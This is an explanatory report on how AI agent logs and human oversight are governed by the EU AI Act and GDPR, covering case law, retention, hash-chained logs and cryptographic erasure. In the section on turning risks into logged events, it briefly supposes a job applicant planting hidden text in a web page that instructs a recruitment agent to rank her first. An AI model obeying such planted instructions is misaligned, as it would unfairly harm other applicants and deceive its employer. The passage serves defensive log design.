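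The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Final Report Volume 1* (2025) concluded that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the early version of Horizon was capable of error, while the organisation "maintained the fiction" that its data was always accurate. More or better audit data would not have changed this. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, the Post Office could have obtained the knowledge by asking for it and, as prosecutor, had the power to drop a case, but it lacked the intention to find out.

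Tracking the share of disputed cases in which somebody independent obtained and read the audit data might have exposed the problem early. An organisation that runs agents can compute the same figure from its complaints and the access records of its log store. It could inflate the figure by opening each log for a moment, so only cases in which the reader wrote down what the log showed about the disputed event should count.

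Testing of this kind also gives people a reason to keep things out of the record. In 2013 a lawyer advising the Post Office had to explain its basic duties to disclose evidence, and some staff then suggested not recording information, in the hope that nobody would have to disclose it. People whom an agent's log might embarrass should therefore not decide what it contains, and auditors should look for known incidents and complaints that have no matching entry.

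## Meeting the logging and oversight duties of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes logging and human oversight duties on the providers and deployers of AI systems it classes as high-risk. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A company that builds an agent for its own staff is usually both.

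### Which agents are high-risk

Whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on what its provider intends it to do. An agent can qualify in two ways. Article 6(2) covers the uses in Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring, education and migration management. Article 6(1) covers agents that are products under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, or safety components of those products, if those laws require an independent assessment before sale.

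An agent that edits code or books travel is therefore normally outside the high-risk rules, however many tools it has. *Agentic process evidence* adds that the rules do not automatically cover a development tool just because of the product it helped to build. If a coding or travel agent is used to screen job applications, however, the rules do apply. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines a recruitment system that relies on another company's language model. The system is high-risk even though human resources staff make the final decision. The company that builds the model into the system is responsible for compliance but may lack technical information that only the model's developer has.

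A disclaimer in the manual may not exempt an agent from the rules, because the Act's definition of "intended purpose", reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, covers sales materials and promotional statements as well as instructions. A deployer can also become a provider by changing a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. For example, an HR department that connects a general office agent to its applications inbox and tells it to rank candidates may take on a provider's duties without writing any software.

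Article 6(3) makes an exception for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task such as converting CVs to a common format. The exception does not apply if the system profiles people, which ranking candidates usually involves. A provider that relies on it must still register the system in the EU database, as the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes.

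The clinic's referral agent is harder to classify. It is probably not high-risk if its provider intends it only to draft letters for a doctor to check. If the provider intends it to judge how urgently patients need care, it may count as a medical device, which could make it high-risk under Annex I.

### When the duties begin

The AI Act's logging and oversight duties begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Many guides still give 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) changed the starting date in July 2026. According to recital 40, standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The binding wording is in the amended *Article 113*.

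The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain every article on logs and oversight in the table below except Articles 72 and 73. Those two are in Chapter IX, as is Article 86, which lets people affected by certain decisions obtain an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to Mahale, Articles 73(6) and 86 have applied since 2 August 2026. If so, people have a right to an explanation 16 months before the Act requires anyone to keep the log that could support one.

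A provider could challenge this view by arguing that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, because the delay also covers nearly all of Article 6, the rule that determines which systems are high-risk. Until a court or authority settles the point, it is safer to prepare now for incident investigations and requests for explanations.

Systems already on the market have a grace period under Article 111(2). If a provider lawfully supplied at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date, it may continue to supply more units without new obligations until the design changes significantly. This test is hard to apply to agents because their providers often replace the model or add tools, and the amending regulation does not list which changes count as significant. A provider that relies on the grace period will need release records to show what changed and when.

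The amending regulation moves machinery out of the main high-risk regime. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

### What each article requires

| Article | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use |
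| 19(1) | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for an appropriate period of at least six months |
| 21(2) | Provider | Give a competent authority access to those logs on a reasoned request |
| 26(2) | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it |
| 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor the system's operation and act on risks and serious incidents |
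| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for the same period as the provider |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents and investigate them |

#### The capability to log

Article 12 is a rule about design. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events relevant to three purposes:

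- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider monitor the system after it reaches the market
- helping the deployer monitor its operation

A substantial modification is a change that affects a system's compliance or alters its purpose, and that the provider did not foresee in the original conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements). Letting a shortlisting agent send rejections could be one.

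The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification (identifying people at a distance, for example by their faces). Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For credit scoring, recruitment and every other high-risk use, the provider must work out what to record from the Act's three purposes for logging.

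#### Oversight during use

Article 14 requires systems to be designed, including with a suitable interface, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. Where appropriate, these people must be able to monitor, override and interrupt the system, and to stay aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

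If a recruitment agent e-mails a rejection as soon as it has scored an application, nobody has time to override the decision. The provider could hold each message until a recruiter has reviewed it, or prevent the agent from sending rejections at all.

The deployer then has to find suitable overseers. The 2026 amendments softened the Act's general AI literacy duty, so organisations must support their staff's learning but need not guarantee any individual's level of knowledge. Article 26(2) still requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have competence, training and authority. A recruiter who may comment on the agent's ranking but not change it would lack the necessary authority.

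#### Keeping the logs and handing them over

Providers and deployers each have to keep only the logs under their own control. If a vendor hosts the recruitment agent, the vendor may hold the tool calls, the employer the record of who approved each shortlist, and the model's developer the full reasoning. Mahale points out that no single party has to hold the whole trace. The contract between them should therefore specify who keeps each part and how the others can obtain it.

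Six months is the minimum period for keeping logs, and the period must also suit the system's intended purpose. Nick van Terheyden won his case against Cigna seven months after his blood test, so a log deleted at six months would have been gone before the outside reviewer decided. The Act requires providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years. Other law, in particular data protection law, can change the period for logs, and financial institutions keep them as part of the records that financial services law requires.

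Authorities can obtain the logs from the provider under Article 21(2), again only to the extent that the provider controls them. They can see source code only if the provider's documentation and data prove insufficient. The amending regulation clarifies that public bodies that protect fundamental rights should send their requests for information under the Act to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act nationally. These bodies keep any power that other laws give them to ask a company directly. But the logs an authority obtains may contain little, because the provider chose how much detail to record.

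#### Monitoring and incidents

Under Article 26(5), AESIA expects deployers to detect serious incidents so that they can inform the provider and interrupt the system. The provider must use data from deployers and other sources to check that the system still complies. Where relevant, it must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which matters when one company's agent negotiates with another's. The Commission must publish guidance on the provider's monitoring plan, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

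After a serious incident, Article 73(6) requires the provider to investigate. During the investigation, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. For an agent, even rewriting its standing instructions could be such an alteration. The provider should preserve the exact model version, instructions, tools and permissions before anyone tries a fix.

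### Complying with one duty does not prove the other

Because logging and oversight are separate duties, a system can fulfil one and breach the other. If a recruitment agent recorded every step in a tamper-evident log but sent each rejection before a person could intervene, it might meet Article 12 but would probably breach Article 14. An agent that waited for a recruiter's approval and stopped at once when told to might satisfy Article 14, but it would breach Article 12 if it recorded nothing.

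A deployer can breach the Act even if the provider complies with it. An employer might buy an agent with good logs and a good approval screen, then give one untrained recruiter 300 shortlists a day to approve. The fault would lie in how the employer assigned the work, which Article 26(2) governs, and the log could help to prove it against the employer.

An auditor should ask for different evidence for each duty. A test that the system records the right events helps show compliance with Article 12. For Article 14, the auditor needs to see somebody stop or override the agent in time. Training records, job descriptions and the results of tests with planted errors are better evidence for Article 26(2) than the existence of a log.

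### What the standards cover

Companies usually look to technical standards for the detail that a law leaves out. If the Commission publishes a reference to a European standard in the Official Journal, authorities presume that anyone who follows the standard complies with the requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Mahale had found no such reference for the AI Act by September 2026.

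Two standards on logging are well advanced. One is the international standard ISO/IEC 24970, which describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events in AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that it had reached its final draft. The German standards body DIN already uses the designation "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*, but still lists the European version as a final draft. This is not enough to establish that the international standard has been published.

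The other standard is the European draft prEN 18229-1, which AESIA lists as covering logging, transparency and human oversight. Its public enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies collect comments, ran until 20 August 2026. Smith explains that the European standards refer to the international technical work and map it to the Act's requirements. Following ISO/IEC 24970 alone may therefore not be enough to comply with Article 12.

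Providers will probably still have to decide which events matter under both standards. ISO/IEC 24970 is for use with a risk management system, so the provider has to assess for itself which risks the log should reveal. The contents of prEN 18229-1 are not public, but the Commission's request for it gives little direction on record-keeping. The Commission asks for specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 12". Mahale calls this circular, because the Act leaves the detail to a standard and the request for the standard refers back to the Act.

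### From a risk to a logged event

AESIA offers a method for deciding which events to log. The provider starts with the list of risks and countermeasures from its risk assessment. For each countermeasure, it decides whether anyone will need evidence of a particular event. If so, it defines the event and the record that the system should create.

AESIA's insulin-delivery example shows how this could work. The system might give too much insulin, causing the patient's blood glucose to fall dangerously low. An alert when glucose is too low or when the system gives several doses in a short time could reduce this risk. After an emergency, investigators would need to know whether the alert came soon enough, so the system logs the alert. To judge its timing, they would also need the doses, glucose levels and other treatments in AESIA's list.

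AESIA's list has no field for a person's response to an alert. This method would also supply one if the provider treated that response as a separate countermeasure. The log would then record who received the alert, when they opened it, and whether they stopped the system.

The same reasoning applies to the recruitment agent. Suppose one risk is that an applicant hides text in a web page telling the agent to rank her first. A rule that the agent may read only the documents applicants submit would be the countermeasure. The log should then record any attempt to open another source, including attempts that the harness refuses, since those may be the first sign that the hidden text has worked.

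### Does Article 12 require a record of every step?

The dispute is over what Article 12 requires logs to include. Suppose the recruitment agent reads an application, searches the employer's records, summarises what it finds and gives the applicant 38 points out of 100. Article 12 might require only a record that the system scored the application at 14:02, or it might also require records of the search, the summary and the recruiter's response.

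Mahale argues that the text of Article 12 covers only the system as a whole. None of the article's three purposes for logging mentions a system's internal components. The first is to identify whether the system presents a risk. The second concerns the system's performance and its interaction with other AI systems, not interaction between its own parts. The Act's provisions on high-risk documentation and record-keeping do not contain the words "agent", "orchestration" or "reasoning", and they use "step" only to mean a step in development. A provider's log could therefore serve all three purposes without showing which search or tool call decided a case. Such a log would fail Janssen's criterion, because runs with different causes could leave the same record.

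Article 12(2) can also be used to argue for more detailed logs. It requires "a level of traceability of the functioning" of the system that is appropriate to its intended purpose, and an agent functions through a series of steps. The log must also help to identify situations that may lead to a risk. If the agent follows a hostile instruction in a document, that situation arises when it reads the document, and a record of the final score would not reveal it.

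The third purpose gives some support for recording what people do. AESIA connects it with human oversight and gives the example of a system for promoting employees, which records who performed each action, what the assessors wrote and why they made each decision. The interaction-trace schema would also record changes of control and attempts to repair misunderstandings. However, AESIA's guide is not binding, and its examples are suggestions.

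The rule on biometric identification requires the log to name the people who verified a match, which shows that a log under Article 12 can include human actions. But the drafters specified this only for biometric identification, which suggests that they did not mean to require it for every use.

Mahale argues convincingly against a general duty to record every step. But a list of final scores may not be enough, because the provider must still show that the log serves the three purposes for its particular system. For an agent that searches databases and sends messages, a log probably couldn't do this without the consequential tool calls and their results. The text gives weaker support for recording every exchange with a person, though a deployer can hardly monitor an agent without knowing when somebody overrode or stopped it.

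The final version of prEN 18229-1 may settle the question in practice for companies that follow it, although only the courts can give a binding interpretation of the Article. A provider that doesn't want to wait can record each consequential tool call, its result and every human decision about it, which should be enough under either reading of the requirement for individual steps. This log will contain much more personal data about applicants than a list of scores would.

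## Keeping agent logs lawfully under data protection law

A recruitment agent's log contains applicants' CVs, the agent's comments on them and the names of the recruiters who approved its decisions. Nearly all of this is personal data, which under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, is any information relating to an identifiable person. The employer is the controller, the body that decides why and how to use the data, and each applicant is a data subject.

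The employer needs the log to show that its agent handled people's data lawfully. But keeping the log is itself a use of personal data, so the employer also needs a lawful reason to keep it, limits on who may read it and a date for deleting it. Without these, keeping the log can breach the GDPR even if the agent handled the data lawfully.

### The log as evidence

Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires the controller to comply with the regulation's principles and to be able to demonstrate that it does. If an employer claims that its agent reads only the documents applicants submit, a record of the agent's tool calls is the obvious proof. The log also helps meet Article 32's requirement for appropriate security, because it can show that an agent opened files it had no reason to open.

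Logs are especially useful after a breach. Suppose an agent e-mails a list of applicants to the wrong company. Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the employer normally has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The notice should describe what happened and roughly how many people and records it affected. If the log links the message to its source file, the employer can count the applicants in minutes. The employer may send details in stages, and it must document every breach, including those it does not have to report.

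The log store can also be the source of a breach. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys. An agent's log store is also an attractive target because it collects data the agent has read from many different places.

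Article 25 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive requires police and prosecutors to log when they collect, alter, consult, disclose, combine or erase personal data in automated systems. The GDPR doesn't explicitly require controllers to log each use of personal data. Under the Directive, logs of consultation and disclosure must let a reader establish the reason, the date and time and, as far as possible, who was involved. These logs may be used only for checking lawfulness, self-monitoring, security and criminal proceedings. A company could sensibly adopt a similar restriction for its agents' logs.

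### What people can learn from the log

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right of access to their data and to information about its use. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) applied this right to logs in *Pankki S* (2023). An employee of a Finnish bank, who was also its customer, learned that colleagues had looked at his customer file several times in late 2013. In May 2018, after the bank had dismissed him, he asked who had looked, when and why. The bank said it had been checking for a conflict of interest because a client's debtor shared his surname, but it refused to name the staff.

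The Court held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the consultations. It reasoned that a person can use log data to see how often and how intensively an organisation consulted their file, and so check whether the stated purpose is plausible. He was not entitled to the employees' names unless they were essential for exercising his rights, and even then the employees' rights had to be taken into account. If he doubted the bank's explanation, he could complain to the data protection authority, which can demand the full information.

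An agent has no privacy of its own, so a company can identify it freely. But the people who instructed it or approved its actions are in much the same position as the bank's staff. Employees who act on the controller's instructions are not "recipients" of the data, but outside companies, such as the one that hosts the model, generally are. The Court has held that people may ask for the specific recipients of their data, so the log needs to record which outside services received a person's data, including services that a sub-agent called.

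Finding these entries may be difficult. If an agent searches 4,000 personnel files and reads 12, the log has to show which 12 people it read about. An index linking each person to the runs that involved their data makes the entries findable, but it is also a new collection of personal data and needs strict access controls. Not every entry belongs in the index. Mondaq's *insight into personal data processing includes log files* points out that a record of employees entering a building is not personal data about the customers whose files are inside. Similarly, an entry that only records an agent starting work is not about everyone in the database.

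#### Explaining an automated decision

Where a decision is automated, Article 15(1)(h) also gives the person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the CJEU considered the case of a woman who could not get a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because an automated assessment had found her not creditworthy. The information she received from Dun & Bradstreet suggested that her credit was very good.

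The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet that requirement. An employer therefore can't answer a rejected applicant by just sending them the agent's log, but it still needs the log to find out which procedure the agent applied.

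For profiling, the Court suggested it might be enough to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result. An employer could take the stored input for an applicant who scored 38, change her three years of experience to five, and run the scoring step 20 times with each version. If the average rose from 38 to 61, the employer could tell her how much two more years of experience would have raised her score. The employer should do this soon after the decision, while the same model is still available.

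An explanation may involve trade secrets or other applicants' data. The Court held that a controller who objects on either ground must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot exclude access in every case that involves trade secrets.

### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), the CJEU (2023) described the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has given explicit consent. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data. For decisions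 based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave only a broad outline and argued that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that the score itself was an automated decision whenever the bank "draws strongly" on it, because a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Otherwise neither company would have had to explain the score, since SCHUFA would have made no decision and the bank did not know how the score was calculated.

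A vendor whose agent scores applicants for employers could be in SCHUFA's position. Suppose the agent scores 700 applicants below 50 and the employer rejects 693 of them, or 99%, which looks like "almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the ruling relied on a factual finding about how the bank behaved. The same score could therefore be a decision when one employer uses it but not when another does. The vendor would need each customer's approval records to know whether its scores count as decisions there.

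If one company both runs the agent and takes the decision, the main question is whether its staff play a real part in the decision. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, require oversight that is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The Court cited these guidelines in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The person overseeing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it and should consider all the relevant data. The controller should also record how far people are involved and at what stage. Under a similar test that the UK wrote into statute in 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

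The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to Uber in April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and argued that its staff had made the decisions. The court was not persuaded that the staff's role had been much more than symbolic. Uber had to prove human involvement, and the existence of a review team was not enough.

datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, suggests that a log of who reviewed a decision and when helps to ensure that oversight is real. A name and a time are not enough for the guidelines' test, which also calls for evidence of what the recruiter could see, how long they had and whether they were free to disagree.

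### Logging as a use of personal data

#### A reason to keep the log

Every use of personal data needs one of the legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. For a high-risk agent, the natural basis will be the AI Act's obligation to keep logs, once that obligation applies. Until then, and for all other agents, most companies will have to rely on legitimate interests. This requires them to identify a real interest, such as investigating misuse, show that the log is necessary for it, and weigh it against the interests of the people recorded. Public bodies carrying out their tasks generally need a basis in law instead.

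Consent is a poor legal basis for an audit log. People can withdraw it at any time, and employees may not feel free to refuse it. An agent that reads a user's inbox also collects messages from people who don't know the agent exists and so haven't consented.

#### Limits on purpose and content

Under the principle of purpose limitation, a company that keeps a log to investigate incidents can't freely use it for another purpose. Training a new model on the log or using it to rank employees would be a new purpose, and the company would have to show that it was compatible with the first or find a separate legal basis. Access controls can enforce this if each request to read the log includes a purpose and the store records it.

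The GDPR also requires data minimisation, which means limiting personal data to what the purpose needs. This is most effective before the data reaches the log. If an agent asks for an employee's start date and the tool returns the whole personnel file, the model receives the file and a complete log stores it. If the tool returns only the date, the rest of the file reaches neither the model nor the log. The harness can also remove passwords before it writes an entry, and log a pointer instead of a copy when another system already stores a document securely.

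Article 9 prohibits the use of data about health, religion, trade union membership, sexual orientation and several other subjects unless a specific exception applies in addition to an ordinary legal basis. The exceptions don't include legitimate interests or security logging in general. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the CJEU held that the prohibition covers a whole set of data if even one item is sensitive and the company can't separate the items when it collects them.

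That ruling is a problem for agents that read an inbox or calendar, which will almost certainly contain something sensitive, such as a hospital appointment or an invitation to a union meeting. A company could keep the agent out of folders likely to contain such data, filter tool results before logging them, and store free text separately from structured events. These measures reduce the problem, but the company still needs a legal exception to process any sensitive data that remains, and if it can't find one, it should not give the agent access to the inbox.

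#### Employees in the log

The records used to check whether people really oversee AI agents also show in detail how employees work. A table of how many seconds each approver took can reveal that nobody reads the proposals, but a manager could also use it to discipline the slowest approver, who may well be the most careful.

In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of an engineer whose employer had read his messages and then dismissed him. It found that the national courts had failed to protect his privacy, partly because they had not established whether he had received advance notice of the nature and extent of the monitoring. National employment law may add conditions. In Germany, for example, a works council has a say in introducing technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

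An organisation should therefore tell approvers what it will record and why before it starts recording. It can report response times by team and look at individuals only for a specific reason, such as when someone approves requests faster than anyone could read them. It makes sense to set these limits in the impact assessment that Article 35 of the GDPR requires for uses of personal data likely to pose a high risk to people.

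#### Outside companies

The company that hosts the model or the log usually acts as a processor, handling personal data on the controller's behalf. Article 28 requires a contract that binds the processor to the controller's instructions and to appropriate security. The contract must also cover confidentiality, subcontractors, help with access requests and breaches, and the deletion or return of data when the service ends.

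For agents, the contract should also specify how long each company keeps prompts and outputs, including copies it uses to detect abuse, and whether it may use them to improve its models. If the vendor itself decides on such a use, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. The employer has to know about every copy, because deleting its own log does not delete the vendor's copies.

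### Erasing text from a permanent record

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people have their data erased in several situations, for instance when the controller no longer needs it. It exempts data that EU or national law requires the controller to keep and data needed for legal claims. A job applicant therefore can't force an employer to delete a log that the AI Act obliges it to keep. But once the reasons for keeping the data are gone, the controller must delete it even if nobody asks.

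This seems to conflict with a hash chain, in which changing an old record breaks the chain from that point on. The solution is to keep the text out of the chain. For each piece of text m, the software generates a secret random value s, called a salt, and computes

c = H(s || m).

The result, c, is a commitment. It ties the record to the exact text without revealing it, and it is the only trace of the text in the chain. The software encrypts the text and the salt together with a new key, then stores the encrypted data and the key separately from each other and from the chain. To check the text later, a reader decrypts it, recomputes c and compares the result with the chain.

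The employer erases the text by destroying the key. The table shows how this affects each part of the record for one rejected applicant.

| Part | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Time, random run number, event type and commitment | Unchanged, and still passes every check |
| Content store | Encrypted application, score, comments and salt | Unreadable, then deleted |
| Key store | The key to that content | Key destroyed |
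| Index | Links the applicant's name to the run number | Link deleted |

The main reason to destroy a key as well as the stored text is that an old backup of the content store may survive for months, and nobody can read it without the key. The employer also needs to keep backups of the key store only briefly, or somebody could restore the key from them. NIST recognises this technique, cryptographic erasure, as a way to clear storage media, provided that the encryption was sound and every copy of the key is gone. Reviewers' exports and debugging files may contain the text in readable form, so the employer has to find and delete those separately.

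Encrypting each piece of text with its own key works better than using one key per person, because a single e-mail may concern five people. If one of them has a right to erasure, the employer can save a version without her details, add its commitment to the chain and then destroy the key to the original.

#### Why a plain hash is not enough

Without a salt, an attacker can recover m from H(m) if m has few enough possible values. Nobody can calculate the text backwards from its hash, but the attacker can hash every possible value until one matches. A nine-digit identity number has only a billion possible values, and a computer that calculates a billion hashes a second can try them all in about a second.

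In 2014, New York City released records of 173 million taxi trips, with plain hashes in place of driver licence and taxi medallion numbers. The software developer Vijay Pandurangan reversed all the hashes within about two hours, because the numbers follow a few known patterns.

Longer text can also be easy to guess. Suppose an employer sends every rejected applicant the same letter, changing only the name and a score from 0 to 100. With 5,000 applicants, there are 5,000 × 101 = 505,000 possible letters. The same computer could find the one that matches a given hash in about half a millisecond, which would reveal who was rejected and with what score.

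A secret 16-byte salt can take 2^128 values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. An attacker who doesn't know the salt would have to try each guess about the text with every possible value, which would take about 10^22 years per guess at a billion hashes a second. If the salt is stored beside the hash in the chain, the attacker can include it in each guess and again find the identity number in about a second.

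The software should also use a new salt for each hash. If the whole log shared one secret salt, equal texts would give equal hashes, so anyone could see that two entries concerned the same number. The employer also couldn't erase one person's data by destroying that salt without losing the ability to check everyone else's.

#### Whether destroying a key counts as erasure

The GDPR does not define erasure. In 2018, Austria's data protection authority accepted that an insurer could comply by making a person's data anonymous instead of deleting the whole record. In draft guidelines of April 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, advised against putting personal data directly on a blockchain and said that hashes of such data may also be personal data. Neither the decision nor the guidelines are about agents' logs, but together they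 support storing the logs' content outside the chain and leaving in the chain only a value that nobody can connect to a person.

A pending CJEU case about a baptismal register may clarify the matter. A man who had left the Catholic Church asked the Diocese of Ghent to erase him from the register, and the diocese crossed out his details but left them readable. According to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), an Advocate General, who advises the Court, concluded in October 2026 that the man may seek erasure unless the Church can show compelling grounds or a valid archiving purpose. Under the opinion, which does not bind the Court, if erasure is required, the diocese must obscure the identifying details but may keep the date and place of the baptism if they no longer identify him.

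If the Court agrees, marking a log entry as "deleted" while the text remains readable will clearly not be enough. Keeping the entry's time and type may be acceptable, but these can also identify a person. If the chain records a rejection at 14:02 and the mail server records a message to one applicant at the same time, anyone with both logs can work out who was rejected. The employer has to check what other systems still hold before it treats the remaining entry as anonymous.

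#### What erasure costs the investigator

After the key is gone, nobody can recover the text from the chain or check whether a copy from elsewhere is genuine, because checking requires the salt. A rejected applicant who expects a dispute could ask for a copy of the text and its salt before erasure. She may also be able to prevent deletion, because Article 18 lets people ask a controller to keep data it no longer needs if they need it for a legal claim.

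A dishonest operator can also destroy keys to remove embarrassing text. The chain should therefore record every key destruction, with the date, the reason and who authorised it, but without the applicant's name. An auditor can then compare these entries with the retention schedule and the register of erasure requests. For example, if the operator destroyed 40 keys the day after an incident and the register contains two requests, the operator needs to explain the other 38.

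### How long to keep each part

The GDPR sets no fixed retention period. It requires the controller to keep identifiable data no longer than needed for its purposes, which differ between parts of a log. datenschutz notizen argues that the AI Act's six-month minimum helps a company justify keeping logs for that long. The argument is reasonable for high-risk systems, but it doesn't support keeping everything for years.

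The periods below are a starting point for a company to adapt and not legal limits.

| Part of the log | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full text of routine runs | 3 months | Allows for monthly reviews and most complaints, but holds the most incidental personal data |
| Full text of runs that rejected someone, moved money, deleted data or wrote to an outsider | 12 months, or until the deadline for a challenge if later | Disputes such as the Cigna appeal can outlast six months |
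| Response times of named approvers | 3 months, then team figures only | Tests need recent individual data, but trends do not |
| Events without their text | 3 years | Shows patterns across releases and supports answers to authorities |
| Records of who read the log | 1 year | Reveals misuse of the log itself |
| Commitments and release records | 10 years | Matches the AI Act's period for technical documentation and contains little personal data |
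| Anything under investigation or a court order | Until someone lifts the hold | Deletion could destroy evidence |

For a high-risk system, it is safer to raise the three-month periods to at least six months. The period for access records follows a 2021 recommendation by France's data protection authority, the CNIL, that organisations normally keep such records for six months to a year.

The schedule greatly reduces the amount of text at risk. An organisation with 20,000 runs a month that keeps everything for a year holds 240,000 transcripts. If 1,000 runs a month are consequential and the rest are routine, the schedule cuts the total by 71%, to 12,000 consequential transcripts and 57,000 routine ones.

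Reviewers have to work within these periods. If logs are deleted after three months and the team that samples routine runs is four months behind, the logs will be gone before anyone reviews them. Deletion should also run automatically and leave a record, because data tends to be kept past the limit when somebody has to remember to delete it.

### When a court forbids deletion

A lawsuit can override even a well-designed deletion schedule. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in New York, and they argued that chats OpenAI was deleting might show ChatGPT reproducing their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve, until further notice, all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

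OpenAI normally removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, but the order required it to keep them, even if users had deleted them for privacy reasons. The order affected consumer ChatGPT users and many business customers who used OpenAI's API. ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and customers with an agreement that OpenAI would retain no data were exempt. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld it in June.

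The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, and in October the court approved an agreement between the parties confirming this. OpenAI returned to its usual deletion periods but still had to keep the data it had already saved under the order, along with data from accounts the publishers had flagged. Judge Wang separately ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld that ruling in January 2026.

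For more than four months, a company that ran an agent through OpenAI's ordinary interface could delete its own log on schedule while OpenAI kept a copy of the model's output. The company was not a party to the case and may not have known about it at first. A contract can require a vendor to tell its customers about such an order, if the law allows, but customers are safest if the vendor never stores the data.

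The GDPR's legal-obligation basis covers only obligations under EU or member-state law, so a European company that receives an American order of this kind would need another basis, probably its legitimate interest in defending itself. It would also have to satisfy the rules on sending data outside the EU. Both the legal basis and the transfer are easier to justify for a narrow set of records than for everything the agent wrote.

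The log store should therefore support a legal hold, an instruction that suspends deletion for particular records. Each hold needs a defined scope, a named person responsible and a review date. When somebody lifts the hold, the software should carry out the suspended deletions that are due. Without this function, the only way to comply with an order to preserve records may be to switch off deletion for everyone.

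### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus. The member states' governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). As of late November, the European Parliament had not adopted its position, so negotiations between the two had not begun. The existing rules still apply.

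The proposal would require notification of a breach only if it was likely to pose a high risk to people, and would extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours. The Council kept both changes, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Companies might then report fewer of the e-mails their agents misdirect, which would make their own records of these errors more important.

Controllers could also refuse excessive access requests more easily. Mondaq's *EU Omnibus* describes the Commission's version as covering abusive requests, such as those made for leverage. The Council gives the narrower example of people who send many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. The difference matters to a rejected applicant who asks for the log because she is considering a lawsuit, since an employer might well call that leverage.

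Lawyers and campaigners disagree about how the Council's text would affect pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces a person's name. Lewis Silkin reports that the text would keep the definition of personal data and add an Article 25a that follows the case law, under which data can be personal for one organisation but not for an independent recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports the campaign group noyb's view that user IDs and similar codes would regularly fall outside the GDPR. On either reading, an auditor who holds only the root of a company's hash tree is unlikely to hold personal data. The company should continue to treat its run numbers as personal data as long as it keeps the index linking them to names.

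Noyb also objects to a new Article 88bis, which it believes would make using personal data for AI generally lawful on the basis of legitimate interests. That could make it easier to justify training a model on old logs, although people would keep their right to object.

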